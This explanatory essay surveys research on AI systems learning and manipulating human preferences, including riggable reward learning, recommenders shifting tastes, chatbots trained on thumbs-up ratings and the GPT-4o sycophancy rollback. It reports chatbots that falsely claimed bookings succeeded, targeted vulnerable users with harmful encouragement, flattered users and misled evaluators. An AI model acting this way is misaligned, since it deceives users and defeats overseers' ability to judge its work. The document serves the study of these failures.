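
### Asking a parent for career advice

A value learner has no settled scoring rule to put in the diagram, because it has to work one out from what people say and do. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, study what happens when a system learns its reward function and maximises it at the same time. A *history*, in their terms, is everything the system does and observes from start to finish. A *learning process* is a rule that takes a complete history h and gives each candidate reward function R a probability. The system then chooses the policy with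 the highest value of

Σ P(h | policy) · Σ P(R | h) · R(h)

where the left-hand sum runs over the possible histories and the right-hand one over the candidates. This has the same form as Dewey's formula, and the system again judges each course of events by the goal it would hold at the end of it.

They then define two properties that a learning process should have:

- It is *uninfluenceable* if the reward function depends only on facts about the environment that the system's actions can't alter. Whatever the system observes then only helps it to find out which environment it is in.
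- It is *unriggable* if the system's choice of policy makes no difference, on average, to the reward function it ends up with. To check this, one averages the candidates using the weights P(R | h). The expected value of that average must be the same for every policy, from every point in the history onwards.

A process that fails the second condition is *riggable*.

Their example is a child who can't decide between becoming a banker and becoming a doctor. The child will ask either the mother or the father and adopt the career that parent names. Banking is the easier goal, so the banker's reward function gives a reward of 10 and the doctor's gives 1. The learning rule stays the same throughout, and only the child's beliefs about what the parents will say vary. The figures below are the child's expected reward.

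| What the child believes | Ask the mother | Ask the father |
|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and are equally likely to say "banker" or "doctor" | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Each parent is equally likely to say either, whatever the other says | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | 10 | 1 |

If the parents agree, the process is uninfluenceable, because the right career is already a fact about the family and the child can learn it from either parent.

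If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the process is riggable. The child chooses a career by choosing whom to ask, and it asks the mother because banking gives a reward of 10. An observer would see the same respectful question as before, but the child learns nothing from the answer.

If the parents answer independently, the chance of hearing "banker" is one half whichever parent the child asks, so the process is unriggable. But it is still influenceable, and Armstrong and colleagues prove this with a family in which the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". Suppose some fact about each family determined the right career, whichever parent the child asked. A child who hears "banker" from its mother is certain that banking is right, which is justified only if banking is right in every family where the mother would say "banker", including this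 one. By the same reasoning, being a doctor must be right in this family because the father would say "doctor". Only one career can be right, so no such fact exists, and the child's goal in this family depends on which parent it asks.

This process is unriggable only because the child doesn't know what each parent would say. If it could find out before asking, it could choose a parent who would say "banker", and in three families out of four at least one would. Its expected reward would rise from 5.5 to 7.75, and the process would be riggable. Knowing the answers beforehand can change the child's final goal only when the parents disagree. Unriggability therefore depends on what the system can find out beforehand as well as on its learning rule, which matters for any system that gets better at predicting its overseers.

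The causal test is stricter here. If the learned reward function is a node in the diagram, a process is uninfluenceable only when no path leads from the system's policy to that node. When the parents answer independently, such a path exists, so the process fails the test even though the path's effects cancel out on average.

### Throwing the chess game

An agent can gain by manipulating its learning process even when it can't change the average outcome of that process. Armstrong and colleagues describe an agent that is about to play chess, with a coin toss to decide its side. On heads, it plays White and is rewarded if White wins. On tails, it plays Black and is rewarded if White doesn't win. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two reward functions without swapping the sides. Whether or not it does, it has a one-half chance of ending up with the "White wins" reward, so the process is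 unriggable. But after a swap, the agent is rewarded for White not winning when it plays White, and for White winning when it plays Black. Losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent swaps the rewards and then deliberately loses.

The definition covers how often each goal occurs, but the agent has changed which goal goes with which circumstances. Something similar could happen with the woman's room if it is equally likely to be noisy, in which case she wants quiet, or silent, in which case she wants music. If an assistant could swap her wishes, each wish would be as likely as before, but the assistant would never have to do any work.

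An uninfluenceable process is always unriggable, because the probabilities of the reward functions then come from the probabilities of the environments, which the system's policy doesn't affect. The converse isn't always true, but Armstrong and colleagues prove that, if we allow a larger set of possible environments, we can construct for any unriggable process an uninfluenceable one that gives the same average reward function after every history. The two processes then lead to the same optimal behaviour.

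For the parents who answer independently, Armstrong and colleagues assign a fixed reward function to each of the four possible families. If both parents would say "banker", the function is one and a half times the banker's reward minus half the doctor's, which gives 14.5. If both would say "doctor", the weights are reversed, which gives −3.5. If they would disagree, the function is an even mixture of the two rewards, which gives 5.5. A child who hears "banker" from its mother is equally likely to be in a family where the value is 14.5 or one where it is 5.5, so the average is 10, which correctly matches the banker's reward. The construction is odd because no parent ever recommended one and a half times one career's reward minus half the other's.

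So the theorem is less reassuring than it first seems. It also applies to the chess agent, so some uninfluenceable learner deliberately loses the game too. Cutting the path from a system's actions to its goal stops the system from steering the goal, but doesn't guarantee that the goal is good.

### Accepting a sure loss

Riggable learners have a stranger fault. In the earlier example, the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor". This time, the child loses 1 point for asking the mother, whichever career turns out to be right.

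| | Ask the mother | Ask the father |
|---|---|---|
| Judged as a banker | 9 | 10 |
| Judged as a doctor | 0 | 1 |

Asking the father is better by 1 point on either standard. But the child judges asking the mother as a banker would, which gives 9, and asking the father as a doctor would, which gives 1. So it asks the mother, which is the worse choice under every goal it is considering.

The assistant in the hum example does the same if it goes by the last thing the woman said. If she needs quiet, persuading her scores −1 and doing nothing scores 0. If any room will do, persuading her scores 9 and doing nothing scores 10. Doing nothing scores one point higher in both cases, but the assistant persuades her anyway, because it compares the 9 it gets if she is persuaded that any room will do with the 0 it gets if it does nothing and she still says she needs quiet.

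Armstrong and colleagues prove that an unriggable learner never makes a sacrifice of this kind. A riggable learner need not make one either, but for any riggable process, it is possible to relabel the reward functions, without changing the update rule, so that the best policy guarantees a loss.

So one can fault the assistant without first deciding whether the woman's old or new preference should count. Someone who thinks only her contentment matters, however she came by it, can still reply that 9 is more than 0 and that nobody has lost anything. But that reply gives up the idea that the assistant was learning what she wanted, since on this view there was nothing to learn.

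Small details can make a process riggable. Armstrong and colleagues mention an algorithm that is supposed to ask a user for a secret password and is indirectly rewarded when the user enters it correctly. The algorithm can therefore gain reward by telling the user the password.

Armstrong and colleagues also warn that if people can modify a learning process while it runs, it "will almost certainly be riggable". Those people are part of the world the system acts on, so the system can influence their edits and, through those edits, its own reward function. To avoid this, designers would have to rigorously define many things in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent". They suggest one repair, which is to base the goal on what people would have said under a fixed default policy, and they hope others will find processes that are almost unriggable and easier to change.

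The warning is a problem for anyone who wants a corrigible system, because if the overseer can correct the goal, the system can influence the goal by influencing the overseer. It is also a problem for learning from comparisons because, as Armstrong and colleagues point out, human feedback gathered during optimisation becomes something to optimise. The usual training method for language models avoids part of the problem by keeping the reward model fixed while the language model trains against it. An answer can still sway the people who compare answers in a later round, but the system gets no reward for this in the present round.

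### Would a Bayesian learner manipulate anyone?

A Bayesian learner starts with a probability for each hypothesis and revises it by the rules of probability as evidence comes in. It can't expect the evidence to move its probabilities in a particular direction, because it should then have moved them already. This seems to rule out rigging, and it led to a long argument under Stuart Armstrong's 2016 post, *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process*. CIRL stands for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, an early version of Russell's assistance games.

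Armstrong argued that these designs specify too little about the human. A machine that assumes people are perfectly rational, and can predict and influence what they do, can force someone to confirm, in words or actions, that some easily satisfied reward function is the right one. He thought a more detailed model of human psychology would not help. Someone on a transparent balcony, for example, may feel afraid while knowing it is safe. A machine that had learned to tell such gut feelings from beliefs could use the distinction to reclassify an inconvenient preference as a bias.

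Paul Christiano, first author of the 2017 paper on learning from comparisons, doubted in the comments that anyone had written down a system that would behave like this. In the usual model, a person's preferences are hidden facts that exist before the machine acts, and what the person says is evidence about them, so learning is unbiased whatever the machine does. Armstrong answered that most proposals for value learning break this assumption, and that he was "pretty sure" methods based on approval do too. He added that unbiased updating isn't enough anyway, since a machine that forces someone to answer at random still updates without bias, and the chess example shows much the same thing.

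Christiano asked what would happen if a designer wrongly assumed that people always report their preferences correctly, and the machine could easily get someone to say that they like death. If the machine treats that statement as evidence of a real preference, he argued, its model must leave out its own part in producing the statement. But then the machine has no reason to use its influence. "I literally cannot construct any Bayesian agent that exhibits this behavior," he wrote, except where the designer writes the rule for updating by hand instead of deriving it from a model of how preferences lead to statements, or uses a model in which the machine's actions affect people's preferences. He didn't think that designers would do either.

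Another participant, jessicata, gave a numerical example. A machine assigns a 40 per cent chance that a person likes heroin. Heroin is worth 5 to the person if they like it and −5 if they don't, and going without is worth 0. The machine also assumes that people report their tastes correctly 80 per cent of the time, whether or not they have had the drug. Giving heroin then has an expected value of 0.4 × 5 − 0.6 × 5 = −1, and the machine would learn just as much by asking first, so it doesn't give any. If it did, and the person then asked for more, it would raise its estimate of the chance that they like heroin to about 73 per cent. That conclusion would be wrong, but the machine would not have given the drug in order to reach it, because it didn't expect the drug to change the person's answer.

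The machine needs a second model to plan the manipulation. Suppose it predicts behaviour with an accurate model, in which anyone who has had heroin asks for more, but still infers preferences with the 80 per cent rule. It can predict that giving heroin will bring its estimate to 73 per cent, which would make heroin worth about 2.3 on average, so it gives the drug. jessicata offered a two-model design of this kind as a reconstruction of what Armstrong had in mind, and added that nobody she knew of had proposed it as a way to learn human values.

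Armstrong rejected the reconstruction. In his version, the machine assumes that people are always rational, and it correctly predicts that someone forced to take heroin will want more and that someone left alone will not. Both predictions fit a single fixed preference, namely that people like heroin if forced to take it. He gave a similar example in which someone holds a man at gunpoint and orders him to say that he is perfectly happy. A sensible model concludes that the man is lying, while a model that assumes people are rational concludes that he enjoys being threatened.

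Armstrong's machine has found an absurd preference that fits the facts, and it satisfies that preference. This differs from rigging because the machine has not changed what it takes the person's preference to be, and it breaks no rule of probability. The distinction should matter to a designer because a ban on influencing the learning process would not prevent this failure. More data may not help either, because, as jessicata noted elsewhere in the exchange, someone who likes apples and someone who irrationally acts as if they did will behave in the same way.

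Christiano seems right about the narrow question. If a machine has one consistent model in which preferences are fixed before it acts, its learning process is uninfluenceable, and the 2020 proof shows that such a process can't be rigged. He also granted that specifying how behaviour relates to preferences is very hard, and said he doubted it would prove possible.

His exceptions are harder to avoid than he suggested. *Learning and manipulating learning*, a post introducing the 2020 paper, warns that even a process that has a prior and updates it on evidence can allow manipulation. The child who asks a parent and a developer who trains an assistant on star ratings could both describe what they do that way. In the developer's case, somebody wrote by hand the rule that a high rating means a good conversation. Whether trained systems actually exploit such rules has to be tested by experiment.

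The exception for preferences that the machine's actions affect is more troublesome, because what happens to people does change their preferences. A model in which the woman's attitude to the hum can't change is false, and an assistant that uses it will misread her as soon as she hears about the breathing machine. If the designer corrects the model, the assistant can foresee that talking to her may change what she wants, and the designer must again choose between a target and a fixed standard.

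## What experiments show about trained systems

A system with a control incentive can gain by changing what somebody wants, but training may never lead it to do so. Researchers test this by training systems and observing their behavior. Four results are easy to confuse because each can raise a score.

Suppose the woman bothered by the hum rates her assistant after every conversation. The assistant could change her preference by persuading her not to mind the noise. It could change her belief by convincing her, rightly or wrongly, that the noise will stop on Friday. It could flatter her by praising her patience until she gives it five stars, which need not change her mind about anything. Or it could tell her that a builder is on the way when it never reached one, and get five stars before she finds out. That lie also gives her a false belief, but about the assistant's own work, so it deceives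 the evaluator whose judgement should keep the assistant in check.

### Short-sighted learners that invest in the future

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, found that shortening a system's *optimisation horizon*, the number of future steps it counts when choosing an action, can fail to prevent manipulation even when nobody changes the reward. Designers might hope a short horizon would work because a system that counts only its present reward gains nothing by making a person easier to please later.

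They call an incentive *revealed* if a learner would learn to act on it, given enough capacity and training, and *hidden* if the learner behaves as though it weren't there. To see what reveals a hidden incentive, they built tests so simple that a learner should act on any incentive revealed to it. In one, an agent plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move.

| Reward this round | Defect now | Cooperate now |
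|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | 0.5 | 0 |

Whatever the agent did last time, it gets half a point more now by defecting. But an agent that always defects gets −0.5 every round, while one that always cooperates gets 0. Cooperating gives up some reward now for more later, much like making a user easier to please next week, so an agent that counts only the present round shouldn't cooperate.

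Simple learning algorithms almost always defected, as intended. Krueger and colleagues then added *population-based training*, which trains many copies of a learner at once and regularly replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth. In large populations, the learners often cooperated. Each was still trained to maximise only the present round's reward, but those that had cooperated earlier were getting better rewards when the scores were compared, so selection favoured them.

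Cooperation also arose without competition between copies. Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action from experience, kept cooperating about 80 to 90 per cent of the time in three of five runs. Because it tended to repeat its last move, it mostly tried cooperating in rounds that its earlier cooperation had already improved, and so it overestimated the value of cooperating.

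Companies do something similar to population-based training when they try several versions of a product and keep whichever performs best after a few weeks. This selects for performance over those weeks, even if each version has a shorter horizon.

Krueger and colleagues also built a toy news service, in which a small neural network predicts what each visitor will click on. Placing an article at the top raises that type of visitor's interest in its topic, and visitors come back more often if the top article suits them. The network can therefore become more accurate by learning to predict its visitors better or by ending up with visitors who are easier to predict. In 20 matched pairs of trials, population-based training improved accuracy but also made visitors' interests change faster and further. The audience typically shrank to a single type of visitor within a few hundred steps.

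The researchers built some drift into the service, so the experiment shows only that the training method increased it. The extra drift appeared only in networks with an accuracy above 60 per cent, which suggests that weak learners may look safe because they can't yet exploit the incentive. Some of the drift also didn't involve changing anyone's preferences. If bored readers leave, the remaining readers are easier to predict even if their preferences stay the same.

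The researchers tried a remedy called *context swapping*, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that another learner gets any later benefit from its actions. This mostly worked in the simple tests but failed in the news service.

### Recommenders that move people's tastes

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) studied preference change more directly in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. They simulated users whose tastes are directions on a circle, and each user values an item more the better it matches their direction. All the users start near 130 degrees. Users with tastes near 80 or 270 degrees choose more consistently, so a recommender can get more engagement from them.

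The users also adapt, shifting at each step towards tastes they expect the service to satisfy while giving some weight to their current tastes. Carroll and colleagues adapted this rule from an economic model, and it makes the users rather like Elster's fox, who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour.

The researchers compared a recommender that counts only the present step with one trained to maximise long-run engagement. They then trained another long-run recommender that was also rewarded for showing items that would have suited the users' original tastes, and the tastes they would have developed if the service had picked items at random. The table gives the average total value of the items users chose.

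| Tastes used to value the items | Short-sighted | Long-run | Long-run, with the extra terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those the users had at each step | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Those they started with | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Those they would have had with random items | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The long-run recommender does best when we judge its items by the tastes users have after it has changed them, but the items have slightly negative value by the tastes users started with. This gap measures, in a trained system, the difference between using preferences as a target and using them as a fixed standard. The short-sighted recommender shifted users' tastes in the same direction, but much less. Adding the extra terms to the score kept users closer to their original tastes but reduced engagement somewhat.

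A real company can't observe its users' tastes directly, so Carroll and colleagues trained a second model to infer them from past choices and predict how a new recommender would change them. The model ranked the recommenders correctly but overrated the long-run one, valuing its items at 1.28 by the users' original tastes when the true figure was −0.08. An audit that relied on this model would have detected the problem but understated it.

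Carroll and colleagues say that they chose a set-up in which a recommender would act on its incentive to influence preferences, and that not every real setting will be like this. They also say that nobody had yet measured how much manipulative influence on preferences occurs in practice. Their result shows that ordinary training can lead a system to pursue its objective by changing people's preferences when that is possible and easy, but it doesn't show how easily real people's preferences change.

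### Chatbots trained on thumbs-up

An experiment on language models closely resembles the case of the traveller who wanted a sleeper to Vienna. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots to earn a thumbs-up from simulated users. In one task, a user asks for a ticket, but the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see. Users tend to give bad ratings when a chatbot admits the error. The chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded, to carry on as though it had not yet tried, or to discourage the user from travelling, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in this weather.

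The main experiments started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already been through safety training. In each round, the chatbot talked to users, the researchers trained it on the conversations that had received especially good or bad ratings, and the new version went back to the users. Another language model played the users. Besides booking, the tasks covered three kinds of conversation:

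- In therapy-style conversations, users expressed a strong wish to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and gave good ratings if the chatbot supported them. The chatbot learned to encourage them.
- In political conversations, the chatbot learned to agree strongly with whatever opinion it could infer from the user's question, however extreme.
- In advice conversations, users hadn't decided whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The chatbot learned to leave out the risks, and many more of them went ahead.

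Harmful behaviour, mostly flattery or deception, appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme. In the therapy and political tasks, the chatbot supports a wish or opinion the user already has. The advice task comes closest to changing a preference, since the user begins undecided, but Williams and colleagues call its set-up unrealistic. A simulated user who takes the harmful action has a good experience and may then rate the rest of the conversation more highly, which gives the chatbot an incentive to encourage that action.

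Not everyone would plausibly reward a therapist for encouraging them to take drugs, so the researchers repeated the therapy task with only 2 per cent of users rewarding harmful answers and the rest rewarding good ones. The chatbot learned to use background descriptions of the users to tell the two groups apart. It encouraged harmful behaviour in the vulnerable users, who rewarded it for doing so, and gave the others appropriate advice. The descriptions of vulnerable users hinted that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, but the effect persisted when the researchers removed that hint. It also showed little sign of weakening when the vulnerable group was even smaller.

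The chatbot targets vulnerable users because doing so earns the highest reward. If it encouraged everyone, 98 per cent of users would give it bad ratings, and if it encouraged no one, it would lose the good ratings from the other 2 per cent. This targeting also makes the problem hard to find. On standard tests for flattery and toxicity, the version trained with 2 per cent vulnerable users scored no worse than the original model.

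### Safeguards that hid the problem

Williams and colleagues tried to prevent the harm by mixing ordinary safety data into the training. Even when this data made up three-quarters of the total, it did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. But it improved the chatbot's scores on the standard tests, so a developer who relied on those tests would have underestimated the problem.

They also had a second language model inspect the conversations and remove the harmful ones before training. This often helped, but none of the four versions they tried was clearly best. In the booking task, the filter stopped the chatbot from learning to falsely claim success, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead. The second model recognised a lie more easily than a discouraging remark about the weather. This result is worse for a designer worried about preferences, because users will eventually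 discover that they have no ticket but may never realise that the chatbot talked them out of wanting one.

The researchers also let one of the trained models write out its reasoning before answering. The reasoning almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, even in cases the researchers had written to make this as difficult as possible. Williams and colleagues point out that written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer, so these justifications may not show a plan to manipulate.

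The same effects appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, so they don't depend on one model. But these are small models from 2024, no real person took part, and nearly all the training used conversations of one or two turns. With horizons of up to ten steps, training became unstable and harm didn't increase significantly. The experiments didn't show the slow reshaping of tastes seen in the simulated recommenders.

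### Answers that fool the evaluator

Paid evaluators are harder to target than users, because a model usually has no information about the person who will judge its answer. It can still learn what convinces evaluators in general. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with human evaluators by comparing models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback.

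In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, most of whom described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or students, had three minutes per question to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own tests. Evaluators earned more money for correct verdicts.

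The researchers trained the reading model in two ways, each with a different reward model. One reward model imitated people's judgements of answers to this kind of question, and the other learned from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare the output of two models. The reward for programs depended on whether they passed the two simplest available tests, because a pilot study had found that evaluators mostly relied on a few simple tests.

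| Task | Rise in approval, in points | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | Wrong outputs accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena reward | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but the models barely became more accurate. The reading model learned to invent more convincing evidence and to argue more consistently for wrong answers. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the evaluators' own tests. The evaluators spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model and wrote slightly more tests, so they weren't getting lazy.

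The training behind these results probably wasn't ordinary, which makes them less alarming for the most common way of training chatbots. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that it cut the reading passages so short that about 86 to 88 per cent of the questions were impossible to answer from the text. The reward model didn't see the passage at all. Carroll, who also worked on the recommender and thumbs-up experiments, and his two co-authors accept that human feedback gives models an incentive to mislead. They doubt only that this experiment shows how often ordinary training leads a model to act on that incentive.

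They reran the reading task with the Chatbot Arena reward, gave both models the full passage and switched to a newer language model. Accuracy then rose from 49 to 72 per cent during training, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed close to 50. When they cut the passages again and kept their other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, but the reward no longer rose while accuracy fell. The original effect therefore seems to depend on more than the missing text.

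The original researchers answered that limited information is a realistic part of human evaluation, because people often can't check everything either. This is a reasonable defence of limiting what the evaluators see, but a weaker one for limiting what the model sees, since a developer who wants correct answers will normally let the model read the passage. Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human study or rerun the other two settings, although they found that the code also cut short about a third of the programming problems. The evaluators did accept more wrong answers, but it is unclear how often normal training would have this effect.

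In the reading task, the model usually couldn't find the right answer, and in the booking task, the chatbot couldn't book a ticket. Honest work could hardly raise the score in either task, so training had little to reward except persuasion or deceit. This is an extreme case of the premise that changing a person's mind is easier than giving them what they want. When Chandna and colleagues made honest work possible again, the model learned to do it.

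### The GPT-4o rollback

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to flatter or agree with people at the expense of accuracy. The best-known case in a deployed system began on 24 April 2025, when OpenAI started rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April. The update could have reached a very large number of people, since OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

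OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Its early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings had probably made the sycophancy worse. A post on OpenAI's community forum, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), quotes the company admitting that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

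The checks before launch failed for a related reason. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy. It gave the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the users' reaction and launched anyway. Users' approval was part of both the training reward and the evidence that training had gone well, so a model that had learned to win approval was likely to pass.

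This is the strongest sign that the incentive in the simulations also operates in a real product, but it was not a controlled experiment. The update combined several changes, and OpenAI's account doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings. The account also describes the chatbot's behaviour without measuring its effect on users. Someone whose anger the chatbot fuelled may have come to want something new, or may only have enjoyed hearing that they were right.

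### Conversations that people approve of and regret

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for effects of this kind in 1.5 million real conversations with Claude, a chatbot made by Anthropic, where several of the researchers work. They used an automated tool that let them study the conversations without reading them. The tool checked for signs that a conversation could distort a person's beliefs about reality, or lead them to hand over their value judgements or act against their own values.

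Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a serious risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, or fewer than 1,500 in the whole sample, but people have vastly more conversations with chatbots than the sample included. The risk was concentrated in personal subjects such as relationships and health. Some people asked for word-for-word romantic messages, apparently sent them, and came back for more. In other conversations, Claude confirmed elaborate stories of persecution or called a user's partner toxic.

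The category of value judgements comes closest to preferences, but someone who lets Claude make a judgement for them hasn't necessarily had their values changed. The researchers mostly measured the potential for harm, because a single conversation rarely shows what someone valued beforehand or did afterwards. They did find some people who acted on conspiracy theories that Claude had validated. Others sent messages Claude had written and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

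Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm received a thumbs-up more often than the average rated conversation. They also found that a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers sometimes scored the riskier answer higher. Training on such approval could make these conversations more common, as it did in simulations by Williams and colleagues. But the correlation doesn't show that training had this effect on Claude. Sharma and colleagues suggest that people may simply want to defer to somebody, in which case the chatbot is satisfying a preference it didn't help create.

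Among user-rated conversations, the share with moderate or severe potential also appeared to rise between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. The timing matches the release of new Claude models, but the researchers don't attribute the rise to them, because the mix of people who leave ratings, or how much they trust AI, may also have changed.

### Persuasion on request

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner, Hewitt et al., 2026) reports four experiments, with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations, that tested how well AI systems persuade people when assigned to do so. The systems were more persuasive than laypeople, winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and world championship debaters. This was true even when the experts chose their issues, researched them beforehand, practised for hours and competed for £1,000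 bonuses.

The advantage seems to come from how much information an AI system can supply in a short time. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and message length, coached experts could match it. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reviews earlier experiments that support this explanation, and reports that models persuaded voters in the United States, Canada and Poland by presenting relevant facts and evidence. Studies disagree about how much it helps to tailor messages to the individual, with one finding a significant benefit and another only a small one.

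In earlier work, Hackenburg and other researchers found that the models and prompts that persuaded people most also made less accurate claims. In a later experiment with a single model, *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that 95.7 per cent of the chatbot's claims passed its threshold for accuracy, although the chatbot made almost three times as many claims per message as those in the earlier work. The chatbot still persuaded people less when they knew it was meant to persuade them, so people's resistance depends partly on what they know about the speaker.

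These experiments mainly concern beliefs and opinions. A new belief can change a preference, as it did for the woman who learned about her neighbour's breathing machine, but it doesn't always. The researchers told the chatbots to persuade people, so the experiments also don't show whether a chatbot would try to do so unasked. One objection to the argument that trying to satisfy people's preferences leads a machine to manipulate them was that the machine might be too bad at persuasion to gain from it. These experiments make that objection look weak for written conversation.

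### What nobody has measured yet

The experiments with simulated people give the clearest evidence that an incentive affects behaviour. Krueger and colleagues, Carroll and colleagues, and Williams and colleagues compared behaviour under different training, which gave them good reason to attribute the change to the reward or the training method. Wen and colleagues made the same comparison with real evaluators, but under training conditions that made it hard to succeed honestly. The GPT-4o update suggests that the incentive also affects products, although the resulting behaviour was sycophancy. The persuasion experiments show only that systems can persuade people. The study of Claude conversations shows that people often approve of exchanges that may be bad for them.

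None of this work shows a deployed system changing its overseers' preferences to make them easier to satisfy. Only the simulated recommenders clearly changed preferences in this way, and their users were simple mathematical models. The lack of a real case is weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because these studies of real products weren't designed to detect it. Researchers would need to measure people's preferences before and after they used the system, and compare them with those of similar people who hadn't used it. They would then have to show that the new preferences were easier for the system to satisfy and that its training had rewarded it for producing them.

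Companies already have some of the means to do this. When OpenAI tested its update on a small group of users, it could compare them with people who still had the old version. It looked at users' ratings, their choices between answers and how they used the product. In a similar test, a company could also ask both groups, at the start and again some months later, what they wanted from the chatbot and from the parts of their lives they discussed with it.

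## Which preferences count when preferences change

If a company asks people what they want from a chatbot and asks again some months later, it may get different answers. To judge whether the chatbot served them well, the company has to decide which answers to use. The principle "respect the person's preferences" doesn't settle this, because it doesn't specify whether the earlier or later preferences count.

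*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who has health problems. She asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to disregard that and order fast food. If the assistant refuses, it follows her earlier request and overrides her current one.

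They then change the story so that developers have trained the assistant to maximise Alice's future satisfaction. In training, it learned that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than continually encouraging her to eat well. Alice ends up content with her unhealthy diet, though the Alice who first asked for help would be horrified. Even if she changes her mind by herself, the assistant has to decide which request to follow. But if the assistant changed her mind, it partly caused her later approval, which makes it much less clear what that approval is evidence of.

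### A reward function that depends on a state of mind

Reinforcement learning usually relies on a *Markov decision process*, a model that lists the possible situations, the system's actions, the probabilities of what follows each action, and one reward function. Carroll and colleagues, who include Russell and two of the researchers behind the recommender simulations, add the person's state of mind. Their *dynamic reward Markov decision process*, or DR-MDP, has five parts:

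- S, the possible situations outside the person
- Θ, the states of mind the person could be in, each written θ
- A, the system's possible actions
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), the probability that action a leads from situation s and state of mind θ to situation s′ and state of mind θ′
- R_θ(s, a, s′), the score that the person would give, in state of mind θ, to action a when it leads from s to s′

One event can therefore have several scores. The model keeps separate scores for tonight's fast food based on Alice's preferences when she first asked for help, her preferences now, and her preferences next year.

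"State of mind" covers anything that affects how a person evaluates events, including beliefs and moods. Carroll and colleagues informally define a person's reward function as whatever the best available learning method would infer about her evaluations at that moment. By this definition, someone who turns down breakfast because she has just eaten might count as having a new reward function. They agree that this is debatable, and that it would be better to model appetites and beliefs separately from the reward function. But they doubt that anyone can separate them completely, since that would require identifying a person's "true" reward function apart from all her moods and mistakes, and one may not exist.

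The model's main concept is *normative ambiguity*. A decision process is normatively ambiguous if no single policy has the highest expected total reward under every reward function the person could come to have. If one policy is best under all of them, the designer can use it. Otherwise, she has to choose which state of mind's reward function to use for each step, which is a moral choice as well as a technical one.

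A designer still has to choose which preferences count even if she treats the person's state of mind as one more feature of the situation and uses a single reward function, because she must decide how the score depends on that feature. The obvious rule is to score each step by the person's state of mind at that step, but this is one of the answers in dispute. Carroll and colleagues also prove that an ordinary Markov decision process can express any rule for scoring complete histories, if each situation includes everything that has happened so far. Designers can therefore represent every answer in the standard mathematics, but they need other grounds for choosing one.

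### Bob and the conspiracy theories

Bob dislikes conspiracy theories. At each step, a system can show him some or do nothing. Showing them makes him a conspiracy theorist by the next step, and doing nothing returns him to his ordinary state of mind. In his ordinary state, he gives a score of −100 to being shown conspiracy theories and 10 to being left alone. As a conspiracy theorist, he gives 100 to being shown them and −100 to being left alone.

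Suppose the system adds up the scores Bob gives at each step, based on his state of mind at the time. Carroll and colleagues call this *real-time reward*. The first conspiracy theory scores −100, because ordinary Bob is still judging it. Each later one scores 100.

| Steps counted | Do nothing throughout | Show conspiracy theories throughout |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
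| 10 | 100 | 800 |

The system converts Bob to conspiracy theories if it counts three or more steps, but not if it counts only one or two. This process is normatively ambiguous because ordinary Bob and converted Bob disagree about every step. Over three steps, ordinary Bob would give a system that always showed him conspiracy theories a total score of −300, marking it down even for the steps at which he believed them, while converted Bob would give it 300.

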